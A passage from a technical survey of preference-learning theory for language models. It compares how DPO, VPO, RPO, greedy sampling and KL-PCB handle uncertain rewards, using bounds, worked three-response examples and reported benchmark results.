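The loss depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities, so it can fall while both probabilities fall, as long as that of the rejected response falls proportionally more. The lost probability then goes to responses that annotators never compared. Liu and colleagues give a minimal example with three responses, a, b and c, and a single comparison in which a beat b. The reference policy gives a and b equal probability, so the loss is $\log(1+(\pi(b)/\pi(a))^\beta)$. It is lowest when the policy never answers b, whatever the probability of a. A policy that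 splits its answers equally between a and c therefore has the same loss as one that always answers a, even if c is the worst of the three.

Raising β does not remove this tie. For each comparison, the gradient of the DPO loss raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight. Liu and colleagues point out that β changes this weight but not the gradient's direction.

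### Penalising the best value that a reward allows

VPO changes how the reward is fitted. Let $J^\star(r)$ be the highest KL-regularised value that any policy could reach if $r$ were the true reward. In the offline case, VPO minimises

$$\ell(r) + \alpha J^\star(r).$$

Among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, VPO selects one with a lower $J^\star$, the highest value a policy can attain under that reward function. This disfavours reward functions that give a very high score to some rare response, because they have a high $J^\star$.

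This only works once the level of the reward is fixed. Otherwise, subtracting a constant from every reward would lower $J^\star$ without limit and leave the likelihood unchanged. VPO measures value relative to a calibration policy $\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}$. Chen and colleagues write the calibrated value as

$$J^\star(r;\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}) = \beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}[r(x,y)],$$

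where the first term is the value of the best policy, $\pi_r$. Substituting DPO's formula for $r$ cancels $Z(x)$ again and gives

$$J^\star(r;\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_r(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right].$$

The value is now a log-probability, which a language model can compute directly. Suppose that in the three-response example the calibration policy always answers B. Under the maximum-likelihood rewards, $\beta\log Z$ is 1.85. The best policy for those rewards lowers the probability of B from 0.49 to 0.0003, and 0.25 × log(0.49/0.0003) is also 1.85. Any inflated reward lowers B's probability, so that probability is enough to measure the inflation.

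The offline VPO loss is then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VPO}}(\pi) = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) - \alpha\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}}\big[\log\pi(y|x)\big].$$

The added term is the ordinary supervised loss on responses from the calibration policy. Up to a constant, it equals $\alpha\beta$ times $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{cal}}\|\pi)$, the opposite direction to the KL penalty in RLHF. The RLHF penalty averages over the learned policy's responses, while this one averages over the calibration policy's responses and becomes large when the learned policy assigns one of them a probability near zero.

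Mei and colleagues discuss two choices of calibration policy. Using the reference policy makes the penalty resemble those of earlier conservative methods in offline reinforcement learning. Using the preferred responses in the dataset makes it resemble DPO-Positive, which other researchers had proposed because DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses.

### The same loss from a game

Liu and colleagues reach the same kind of loss from the other side. They begin with a policy that maximises its worst case:

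$$\max_\pi\min_r\;\eta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) + \bar\ell(r).$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average loss per comparison, so $\eta$ corresponds to $\alpha/n$ in VPO and is not $1/\beta$ in this section. The baseline policy $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ corresponds to the calibration policy. Apart from the KL term, this is the relaxation of FREEHAND that Zhan and colleagues suggested without a guarantee.

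If the maximum and minimum can be swapped, the policy is chosen after the reward. The best policy for a reward $r$ is then $\pi_r$, and the game reduces to minimising one loss over $r$, or equivalently over $\pi_r$. Liu and colleagues prove that the order doesn't matter if the reward class is compact and "convex-like". Convex-like means that for any two rewards and any weighting of them, the class contains a third reward whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of their objectives, whatever the policy. Linear rewards with bounded weights satisfy this condition, but the functions that a neural network of fixed size can represent may not.

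For the baseline, Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses. DPO already computes their log-probabilities, so the extra term adds almost no computation. In the case with responses a, b and c, it adds $-\log\pi(a)$ to the loss, which breaks the tie and makes the policy always answer a. Other developers had already combined DPO with a supervised loss because it worked, and Liu and colleagues gave a reason for doing so in terms of pessimism.

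### The three-response example

The derivative of $J^\star$ with respect to the reward of a response is the learned policy's probability of that response minus the calibration policy's. With a quadratic likelihood and standard errors $s_y$, the fitted rewards therefore satisfy

$$r(y) = \hat r(y) - \alpha s_y^2\big[\pi_r(y) - \pi_{\mathrm{cal}}(y)\big].$$

The reduction grows with the variance of the estimate and with how often the policy gives the response. With β = 0.25, α = 2 and calibration on B, solving these equations gives:

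| | Maximum likelihood | VPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward of A | 1 | 0.98 |
| Reward of C | 3 | 1.58 |
| Probability of A | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Probability of B | 0.0003 | 0.02 |
| Probability of C | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| True reward of the policy | −0.97 | 0.63 |

VPO lowers C's reward by 1.42 and A's by less than 0.02, although it was not given the standard error of either reward. The difference comes from the shape of the likelihood. Because few comparisons involve C, lowering its reward by 1.42 raises the loss on the comparisons by only 0.25, whereas lowering A's reward by the same amount would raise the loss by about 100.

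The choice of α matters a great deal:

| α | Reward of C | Probability of A | Probability of C | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.97 |
| 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.48 | 0.51 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1.14 | 0.93 | 0.05 | 0.88 |
| 22 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

At α = 100, the penalty also lowers the reward of A, to 0.26, and the policy answers B about a quarter of the time. As α grows without limit, the policy approaches the calibration policy, which here always answers B and gets zero reward.

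### What the theorems guarantee

Mei and colleagues prove their offline guarantee for linear rewards. Assume that the features have length at most 1, that the true and fitted weights have length at most $B$, and that $\alpha = \sqrt n$ for $n$ comparisons. Write $M = \Sigma + I/n$ for the covariance matrix of the compared features with a small addition. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the suboptimality, here including the KL penalty, is at most a constant times

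$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big[\big(e^B(\sqrt{d+\log(1/\delta)}+\rho)+B\big)\,\|\bar\phi(\pi^*)\|_{M^{-1}} + e^B\rho^2 + B\rho + 1\Big],$$

$$\rho = \|\bar\phi(\hat\pi)-\bar\phi(\pi_{\mathrm{cal}})\|_{M^{-1}}.$$

The norm for the best policy $\pi^*$ is the usual single-policy coverage factor. But $\rho$ contains the features of the learned policy $\hat\pi$, which the developer cannot know in advance. If the learned policy differs from the calibration policy in a direction that no comparison tested, $\rho^2$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound becomes useless. Mei and colleagues say that the $1/\sqrt n$ rate requires data with sufficient coverage, which is a stronger condition than coverage of the best policy alone.

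The theorem for RPO does not have this defect, and it allows any reward class of finite covering number. Liu and colleagues assume that the class contains the true reward and that rewards lie between 0 and $R$. Suboptimality is the gap in true reward, without a KL term, between any target policy $\pi$ and the learned one. Let $C$ be FREEHAND's coverage factor for the target, with $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ as the reference distribution, and let $\iota^2 = \log(\mathcal{N}/\delta)$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the covering number. If $\beta = 1/\sqrt n$ and $\eta = \sqrt{24}\,\iota/\big((1+e^R)^2\sqrt n\big)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

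$$\text{suboptimality}\;\le\;\frac{\sqrt6\,(1+e^R)^2\,(C^2+1)\,\iota}{4\sqrt n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]}{\sqrt n}.$$

A short argument shows where the bound comes from. Let $r_\pi$ be the least favourable reward for the target, and let $e$ be its root-mean-square error on the recorded reward differences. Since the learned policy has the best worst case, its loss relative to the target is at most

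$$\underbrace{C e}_{\text{undervaluing the target}} + \underbrace{\frac{\bar\ell(r^*)-\bar\ell(r_\pi)}{\eta}}_{\text{difference in fit}} + \;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

A reward with error $e$ fits the comparisons worse than the true reward by at least $c\,e^2$ for some constant $c$, apart from a chance term of order $\iota^2/n$. The first two terms therefore sum to at most $Ce - c\,e^2/\eta$ plus the chance term divided by $\eta$. However large $e$ is, $Ce - c\,e^2/\eta$ is at most $\eta C^2/(4c)$. With $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, the whole bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$.

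This answers Kang and Oh's objection that a likelihood penalty has no guarantee unless its multiplier reproduces the constraint. One multiplier can work for all policies if it changes with the amount of data, but the guarantee is weaker than FREEHAND's. RPO's bound contains $C^2$, while FREEHAND's contains $C$, so the number of comparisons RPO needs grows as $C^4$ instead of $C^2$. Dividing $\eta$ by $C$ would restore the better rate, but nobody knows $C$ beforehand.

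The factor $(1+e^R)^2$ is also much larger than FREEHAND's $\kappa$: about 445 compared with about 22 for rewards between 0 and 3. With 100,000 comparisons, 95% confidence, $C = 1$ and a reward class with a single function, the first term of the bound is about 3, which is the whole range of the reward.

### How far the penalty amounts to pessimism

Mei and colleagues show that the VPO policy and its reward form a saddle point, where the policy is optimal for the reward and the reward is the least favourable one for the policy once the likelihood is taken into account. They conclude that VPO applies pessimism without estimating uncertainty. But as with the relaxation of FREEHAND, a single weight corresponds to a confidence set of a different size for each policy. In the three-response example with α = 2 and no KL penalty, the worst case is 0.2 standard errors below the estimate for "always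 A" and 4 standard errors below it for "always C".

For a quadratic likelihood, the penalty can be written out. The policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r] - \frac{\alpha}{2}V(\pi) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the squared standard error of the estimated difference in average reward between $\pi$ and the calibration policy. The whole-policy method for linear rewards subtracts $w\sqrt{V(\pi)}$ instead. The two methods choose the same policy when $w$ equals $\alpha$ times the standard error of that policy. At α = 2 the standard error is 0.36, so VPO is using a width of only 0.73 standard errors. An α of about 18 reproduces the policy with a width of two standard errors, which earned 0.91.

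Since the standard error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, α must grow as $\sqrt n$ to keep the width constant. It does so in both theorems, and in the example, with roughly 510 comparisons, it would be about 22. A developer who follows the ordinary practice of averaging the DPO loss over batches and giving the supervised term a fixed weight in effect makes α grow in proportion to $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. The penalty then doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate, and the policy stays closer to the calibration policy than the evidence warrants. APPO avoids this by using an absolute-difference loss, for which a constant weight is enough.

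The choice of calibration policy also matters, because the formula raises the fitted reward of any response the calibration policy gives more often than the learned policy. With α = 2, calibrating on A, on the reference policy or on the preferred responses gives a true reward between 0.62 and 0.64, about the same as calibrating on B. Calibrating on C raises C's fitted reward to 3.09 and gives a true reward of −0.98, slightly worse than using no penalty. Liu and colleagues therefore require the data to cover the baseline. The preferred responses meet this condition, but each only had to beat one alternative. If both responses in a pair were poor, the supervised term trains the policy to imitate a poor response.

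The equivalence also assumes exact minimisation over all policies. A response that is absent from the comparisons and that the calibration policy never gives appears in neither term of the loss, so its probability falls only because probabilities sum to one. When a neural network raises the probability of the preferred responses, similar responses often rise too, and the theory does not determine which of the others fall. Still, minimising one loss is simpler than training an adversary, and it avoids the risk that the adversary fails to find a minimum and makes the policy too optimistic.

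### Offline experiments

Mei and colleagues first tested offline VPO on two synthetic problems with 10 and 50 possible responses. VPO came closer to the best policy than the maximum-likelihood method did at every dataset size, with results averaged over 50 runs.

They then trained three language models (Llama 2 chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and Flan-T5-XL) on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Each training question gave three comparisons, pairing the correct answer with each wrong one. On the 1,172 test questions, VPO was more accurate than both DPO and IPO, a related method that does not assume the Bradley-Terry model. DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after 1,000 training steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady.

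The steady accuracy fits the theory, but this is a weak test of pessimism. The comparisons contain no annotator error and include every option for each training question, so the data lack the rarely compared responses that pessimism is meant to handle. If the calibration policy gives the preferred answers, the extra term is also supervised training on correct answers, which should help even if no reward is uncertain.

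Liu and colleagues followed the training recipes of two public chat models, Zephyr-7b-beta and Zephyr-7b-gemma, both originally trained with DPO. The first uses the UltraFeedback comparisons and the second a smaller set, Argilla-DPO-Mix-7K. The probability of the preferred responses fell substantially during training with DPO, but much less with RPO. RPO also did better than DPO on prompts like those in the training data and on two public benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. The smaller fall in probability is the more direct evidence, since the supervised term should prevent that fall. However, a supervised loss would prevent it under any theory, so the result cannot show that the benefit comes from pessimism about uncertain rewards.

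### Optimism in online learning

When annotators can compare new responses, a response whose reward is uncertain may be worth trying. Online VPO therefore reverses the sign of the value term and minimises $\ell(r) - \alpha J^\star(r)$. This favours reward functions under which the optimal policy has a higher value. In the policy's loss, the reversed term pushes the policy away from the calibration policy instead of towards it. In each round, the algorithm draws two responses from the current policy, obtains a comparison, adds it to the dataset and retrains.

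Mei and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total shortfall in KL-regularised value over $T$ rounds. For linear rewards in $d$ dimensions it is at most of order

$$e^{2B+B/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa_{\mathrm{cal}}\,d\,T},$$

up to logarithms, where $\kappa_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the largest ratio of the calibration policy's probabilities to the reference policy's. The growth with $\sqrt T$ matches the best algorithms for ordinary rewards, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. The exponential factor is less encouraging. According to Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, InstructGPT worked best with a β of 0.01 to 0.02. With β = 0.02 and $B = 1$, the factor is about 4 × 10²².

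Li and Yan prove that an exponential delay can occur. VPO favours responses whose reward is uncertain relative to the calibration policy, but it compares two of those responses with each other. In their example, one response has a true reward of 1 and two others have 0, the reference policy is uniform, and the calibration policy mostly gives the good response. By chance, the good response may go untested early on. VPO then keeps comparing the two bad ones, which gives no information about how either compares with the good one. With probability at least 16%, the policy stays at least half a point below the optimum in every round up to $e^{r_{\max}/\beta}/2$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest permitted reward. If $r_{\max}/\beta$ is 20, that is about 240 million rounds.

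The three-response example has a similar problem. With optimism and α = 2, C's reward rises from 3 to about 11, and the policy answers C practically every time. Both responses in each new pair are then C, so comparing them provides no information.

If one of the two responses comes from a fixed reference policy and that policy is poor, the new response nearly always wins and the comparison again reveals little. Li and Yan instead compare responses from the current policy with responses from the previous one, and they recalibrate on the current policy in every round. Their algorithm's regret grows as $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is $\sqrt T$ when β is 0 and $T^{2/3}$ when β is 1. It depends only polynomially on the other parameters, but one of these is the number of possible responses, which is enormous for text. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*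 (2025) also attributes the exponential dependence on the reward scale to the algorithms rather than to their analysis, and proposes an algorithm without it. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reviews exploration methods and describes this line of work as measuring regret in preferences instead of rewards.

In practice, optimism has made little difference so far. Mei and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to summarise posts, with a larger PaLM 2 model choosing between summaries. VPO's win rate fluctuated more than online DPO's but ended higher. They also fine-tuned Zephyr-7B-SFT on UltraFeedback prompts, running one round of ordinary DPO and then three rounds of VPO, with a preference model labelling the new responses. They took the DPO results from an earlier paper. AlpacaEval scores below are length-adjusted win rates in percent,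 and MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10.

| Round | AlpacaEval 2.0, DPO | AlpacaEval 2.0, VPO | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.53 | 22.53 | 7.53 | 7.50 |
| 2 | 22.12 | 21.84 | 7.55 | 7.62 |
| 3 | 22.19 | 22.15 | 7.46 | 7.61 |

VPO has the best single score on both benchmarks, by 0.34 and 0.07 points, but on AlpacaEval it leads only in the first round. The model scored 8.01 and 5.30 before any preference training, so nearly all the improvement came from repeated training on new comparisons, which both methods share.

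### What fresh comparisons do to coverage

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why new comparisons help so much even without optimism. They study plain DPO in rounds. In each round, they sample a batch of response pairs from the current policy, have them labelled and train on that batch. Coverage changes from round to round in their analysis, whereas earlier theory treated it as a fixed property of the data. A policy closer to the target produces data that cover the target better, so the next update is more accurate and improves coverage again.

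For policies that are linear in known features before normalisation, let $C_0$ be the worst coverage of the target, measured by feature variances, among policies as far from it as the starting policy may be. To bring the error in the policy's parameters down to $\epsilon$:

- a learner whose comparisons all come from the starting policy needs at least about $C_0/\epsilon^2$ of them in the worst case
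- on-policy DPO needs about $C_0\log(1/\epsilon)$

For an error of 0.01, these are 10,000 and 4.6 times $C_0$, ignoring constant factors. The first is a lower bound for every offline method, including pessimistic ones. Pessimism limits the harm from poor coverage but cannot supply the missing information.

On-policy DPO still depends on $C_0$, but only through the batch size, which must exceed a threshold of order $C_0$. In the worst case, $C_0$ grows exponentially with the distance between the starting policy and the target. The analysis also requires the target policy to vary its responses in every feature direction, which is hard to satisfy when β is small. To remove the dependence on coverage, Kim and colleagues propose using an optimal experimental design to choose part of the data before training, after which two rounds are enough. In their language-model experiments, on-policy DPO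 beat the offline version and improved steadily from round to round.

The three-response example shows that on-policy data are not automatically informative. A pair reveals something about C only if exactly one of its responses is C. Among 1,000 new pairs, the expected number of such pairs depends on which policy produces them:

- the reference policy: 20
- the DPO policy, which answers C 98% of the time: 33
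- the VPO policy with α = 2 and the offline sign: 291

The DPO policy mostly compares C with itself. The pessimistic policy still answers C 18% of the time and usually answers something else, so its comparisons would correct C's estimated reward fastest of the three policies.

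## The KL penalty with the reward estimate used as it is

VPO and RPO add a term that lowers uncertain rewards. In ordinary RLHF, developers use the maximum-likelihood reward estimate unchanged and rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from its errors. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that this can be enough for the policy's suboptimality to fall in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ comparisons, without a confidence set or an adversary. But the constant in their bound grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Pessimistic methods with the same penalty reach the same rate without an explicit exponential factor, and they do far better in the three-response example.

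In greedy sampling, the policy samples from the KL-regularised optimum for the estimated reward, so it does not always give the highest-scoring response. "Greedy" means only that the estimate is not corrected for uncertainty. In this section η again stands for 1/β, so a large η means a weak penalty. Suboptimality includes the KL penalty unless stated otherwise.

### Every candidate policy stays near the reference

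Suppose that all rewards lie between 0 and 1. Whatever the true reward is, the best policy $\pi_f$ is the reference policy reweighted by $e^{\eta f}$, for some function $f$ with values in that range. The key lemma of Wu and colleagues is that every such policy satisfies

$$e^{-\eta} \;\le\; \frac{\pi_f(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} \;\le\; e^{\eta}.$$

The ratio equals $e^{\eta f(x,y)}/Z_f(x)$, where $Z_f(x)$ is the normalising sum $Z(x)$ for the reward $f$. Since $f$ lies between 0 and 1, the numerator lies between 1 and $e^\eta$. The denominator is a weighted average of numbers in the same range, so it lies there too. The ratio therefore lies between $e^{-\eta}$ and $e^\eta$. If rewards span a range of $R$ instead of 1, these bounds become $e^{-R\eta}$ and $e^{R\eta}$.

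All-policy coverage is hard to achieve mainly because, without a KL penalty, the best policy may put all its probability on one response that is missing from the data. The lemma shows that no such policy can be optimal for any permitted reward when the penalty is fixed, so the learner can exclude these policies. Data from the reference policy cover every remaining candidate, with a coverage coefficient of at most $e^\eta$.

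### Why the error falls as 1/n

For a single prompt, the exact solution of the KL-regularised objective implies that the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the optimum $\pi^*$ by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\|\pi^*)$. A second-order Taylor expansion turns this into

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi'}\big[\hat r(x,y) - r^*(x,y)\big],$$

where $\pi'$ is the optimal policy for some reward on the line between $r^*$ and $\hat r$. Wu and colleagues use a slightly looser form, in which the gap is at most η times the mean squared error under $\pi'$. The error of a reward estimate typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, so its square shrinks as $1/n$.

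An example with two responses shows how this differs from ordinary reward maximisation. Suppose that the reference policy gives each response half of the time, and that one is better by 0.1. If the estimated difference is too low by slightly more than 0.1, the worse response looks better, and a policy that maximises the estimate loses 0.1 in expected reward. A KL-regularised policy with η = 2 gives the better response about 50% of the time instead of the optimal 55%, which lowers the regularised objective by only 0.0025. When both the difference and the error are half as large, the first loss halves and the second falls to a quarter. Halving the error takes four times as much data, so the first loss shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ and the second as $1/n$.

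This is due to the strong convexity of the KL penalty, which curves upwards at least quadratically as the policy moves. The objective therefore has a rounded peak, and a small step away from it loses only an amount proportional to the square of the step. Expected reward alone is linear in the policy's probabilities, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of policies, and a small error in the estimate can send the policy to a different corner. Xiong and colleagues' pessimistic bound uses the same KL-regularised measure but adds up uncertainty penalties without exploiting the KL penalty's curvature, so it falls only as $1/\sqrt n$.

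### The theorem for greedy sampling

The expansion leaves one difficulty: the average runs over $\pi'$, an unknown policy that depends on the errors in the estimate. Wu and colleagues get from $\pi'$ to the data in four steps:

1. They bound the gap by η times the mean squared error in reward differences, where one response comes from $\pi'$ and the other from the reference policy.
2. They use the lemma to replace $\pi'$ with the reference policy, which multiplies the bound by an exponential factor.
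3. They replace the reference policy with the distribution of the recorded pairs. This adds a coverage coefficient $C_D$, which is 1 if the reference policy produced both responses in each pair.
4. They bound the error of the maximum-likelihood reward on such pairs by a constant times $\log(N/\delta)/n$, for a class of $N$ reward functions that contains the true one.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the result is

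$$\text{suboptimality} \;\le\; \frac{6\,\eta\,e^{2\eta+1}\,C_D\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

Step 2 changes only one of the two responses, so the theorem's factor of $e^{2\eta}$ could be reduced to $e^{\eta}$. The proof also divides by the smallest slope of the logistic function where it seems it should divide by the square of that slope, which would make the printed constant several times too small. Neither change affects the $1/n$ rate.

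For a million reward functions, 95% confidence and a target error of 0.1, the bound as printed requires about 300,000 comparisons at η = 2 and 13 trillion at η = 10. Replacing $e^{2\eta}$ with $e^\eta$ reduces these numbers to about 41,000 and 600 million.

Wu and colleagues also prove a version without the Bradley-Terry model. In a general preference model, annotators may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no reward function can represent. The goal becomes a policy that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent, with a KL penalty on both players. At the equilibrium of this game, a response's win rate against the equilibrium policy replaces its reward. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the lemma still holds and the error again falls as $1/n$, whereas earlier results for this model had $1/\sqrt n$. However, the constant multiplying $C_D\log(N/\delta)/n$ is much larger, at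 about 2.3 billion for η = 2, compared with about 1,800 under Bradley-Terry.

The same argument works online. In each round, the learner draws one response from its current policy and one from the reference policy, asks for a comparison and refits the reward. The total shortfall over $T$ rounds grows only as $\log T$, again with a factor exponential in $\eta$. The learner needs no bonus for trying uncertain responses because, by the lemma, each response's probability is also at least $e^{-\eta}$ times its reference probability, so the policy continues to sample everything the reference policy samples.

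Their simulations test only this online version. They used linear models with six possible responses and vectors of length five, set η to 1 and ran each method five times. They compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods at two levels of optimism. The total shortfall grew at about the same rate for all of them but was slightly higher for greedy sampling. Greedy sampling also converged in further runs with η at 2 and 3.

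These results are weak evidence about whether an offline learner needs pessimism. The simulated learner could correct its mistakes with new comparisons, and the simulations included no pessimistic method. The penalty was also strong enough that an overestimated reward could not do much harm, because with rewards between 0 and 1 and η = 1, a policy can raise the probability of a response by a factor of at most 2.7.

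### KL-PCB, the pessimistic rival

In *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) keep the KL penalty and add pessimism. Their algorithm, KL-PCB, subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward estimate and then solves the usual KL-regularised problem. It learns from noisy numerical rewards, but the paper also extends the analysis to comparisons.

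The simplest version comes from Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*. It applies when there are finitely many prompts, $S$, and finitely many responses, $A$:

1. Count the number of times $N(x,y)$ that each response occurs with each prompt in the data.
2. Average the observed rewards to get $\bar r(x,y)$.
3. Subtract a penalty: $\hat r(x,y) = \bar r(x,y) - \sqrt{4\log(2SA/\delta)/N(x,y)}$. A response with no observations gets an average of 0 and a penalty of 1.
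4. Return the policy $\hat\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\eta\hat r(x,y)}$.

For a general class of reward functions $\mathcal G$, Zhao and colleagues fit the reward by least squares and make the penalty proportional to $D(x,y)$, where

$$D^2(x,y) = \sup_{g,h\in\mathcal G}\frac{\big(g(x,y)-h(x,y)\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{x',\,y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\big(g(x',y')-h(x',y')\big)^2\big]}.$$

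$D$ is large if two reward functions can agree on typical data but disagree about this response. For linear rewards, $D$ is the matrix norm from the confidence ellipsoid. KL-PCB is then close to the per-response method of Xiong and colleagues, and the advance is in the analysis. For neural networks, computing $D$ exactly is as hard as finding the width of a confidence set, so in practice it requires a heuristic approximation.

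Pessimism changes the proof at the step where the proof for greedy sampling used the lemma. As the reward moves gradually from the true reward $r^*$ to the estimate $\hat r$, the optimal policy changes with it. If $\hat r$ never exceeds $r^*$, the responses with the largest errors lose the most reward, so the policy shifts away from them and the mean squared error under it falls. The error is therefore highest under the true optimum $\pi^*$, so an average over $\pi^*$ can replace the average over the unknown $\pi'$, and the data need to cover only $\pi^*$. If some errors are overestimates, the policy may shift towards the largest ones, and this argument fails.

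The resulting bound is of order $\eta D^2_{\pi^*}\log N/n$, where $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is the average of $D^2$ over the optimal policy's responses. Zhao and colleagues also show that, in the worst case, every algorithm's error must grow with the optimal policy's coverage coefficient.

### Comparing the two guarantees

The next table gives the bounds that Ji and colleagues list for both methods, omitting constants and all logarithmic factors except $\log N$. $C$ is the largest ratio of the optimal policy's probabilities to the reference policy's.

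| | Greedy sampling | KL-PCB, finite version |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Comparisons | Noisy numerical rewards |
| Rewards allowed | One of $N$ known functions | Any reward for each prompt and response |
| Bound under a strong penalty | $\eta e^{\eta}\log N/n$ | $\eta SAC/n$ |
| Bound under a weak penalty | None | $\sqrt{SAC/n}$ |
| Uncertainty estimate | None | A count for each prompt and response |

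The factor $e^\eta$ is 7.4 at η = 2 and 22,026 at η = 10, so $\eta e^\eta$ rises from about 15 to about 220,000. For a fixed $C$, KL-PCB's bound grows only in proportion to η. When any combination of rewards is possible, $\log N$ is roughly $SA$, and the greedy bound is about $e^\eta/C$ times KL-PCB's. By the lemma, $C$ cannot exceed $e^\eta$, and it comes close only if good responses are rare under the reference policy. With $C = 2$, the ratio of the two bounds is about 3.7 at η = 2 and about 11,000 at η = 10.

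This comparison is rough, because the bounds assume different feedback and different reward classes. A preference comparison is less informative than a numerical score. For language models, the number of prompts times the number of possible responses is so large that $\eta SAC/n$ is useless, whereas $\log N$ may be moderate if the reward class generalises well. A larger upper bound also does not prove worse performance, since the bound may be loose. Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary.

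A small case suggests that greedy sampling cannot avoid some exponential dependence in the worst case. Let η = 10, and suppose that the reference policy answers B once in 22,026 times and A otherwise. Both responses have a true reward of 0, but the reward class contains a second function that gives B a reward of 1. B has a 40% chance of never appearing in 10,000 pairs drawn from the reference policy. In that case, the two functions fit the data equally well, and maximum likelihood may return the wrong one.

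In that event, the greedy policy answers B half of the time. Both responses are equally good, so its true reward is unchanged, but it incurs a KL penalty of 0.43. A pessimistic method gives B a reward of 0 and returns the reference policy, which is optimal here. If B had been worth 1, pessimism would have lost only 0.07. The learner must see B to rule out this failure, and the number of comparisons this takes grows as $e^\eta$. The case depends on bad luck with ties, so it does not show that greedy sampling usually fails at η = 10.

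### When the penalty is weak

The $1/n$ rate holds only when the penalty is strong enough for the amount of data. Ji and colleagues prove that KL-PCB's error is of order $\eta SAC/n$ when $\eta^2$ is below about $n/(SAC)$, and of order $\sqrt{SAC/n}$ when it is above. For example, with 100 prompts, 20 responses, a coverage coefficient of 5 and a million observations, the switch occurs at η = 10, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound is 0.02 at η = 2 and 0.1 for every η of 10 or more.

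The rate changes because, under a weak penalty, small differences in estimated reward have a large effect on the policy. If the estimated rewards of two responses differ by $\Delta$, the policy multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\eta\Delta}$. Once typical errors exceed $1/\eta$, an error can move most of the probability from one response to another, much as it does with no penalty. At a fixed η, more data can restore the fast rate because the errors eventually fall below $1/\eta$.

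No algorithm can do better in either regime, apart from logarithmic factors. Ji and colleagues prove this with two kinds of hard problem:

- **Strong penalty.** About half of the responses have rewards slightly above or below 1/2, by roughly $\sqrt{A/n}$. Each response has only about $n/A$ observations, too few to tell which side it is on. The optimal policy gives some probability to every response, so each mistake adds to the loss, and together the mistakes cost about $\eta A/n$.
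- **Weak penalty.** One third of the responses are equally good and the rest are slightly worse. Even a very weak KL penalty makes the optimal policy spread its probability over the whole good third, so the coverage coefficient is only about 3. But the learner still has to separate the good responses from the others. Earlier constructions with a single best response gave a lower bound that was too small by a factor of $\sqrt A$.

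Unequal reference probabilities and additional prompts then introduce the factors $C$ and $S$. These results show that KL-PCB is nearly optimal for finite sets of responses with numerical rewards, but they do not establish this for comparisons or neural reward models.

### Penalties other than the usual KL

The need for pessimism depends on the penalty. Many penalties have the form $\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(\pi(y)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y))]$ for a convex function $f$, and statisticians call these f-divergences. The usual KL penalty has $f(w) = w\log w$, with second derivative $1/w$. Its curvature fades as the ratio $w$ grows, so the penalty resists a further increase least strongly for responses whose probability has already risen a lot. If the second derivative of $f$ is instead at least some $\alpha > 0$ at every ratio, the policy that is optimal for the estimated reward satisfies

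$$\text{suboptimality} \;\le\; \frac{\eta}{2\alpha}\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\big(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y)\big)^2\big].$$

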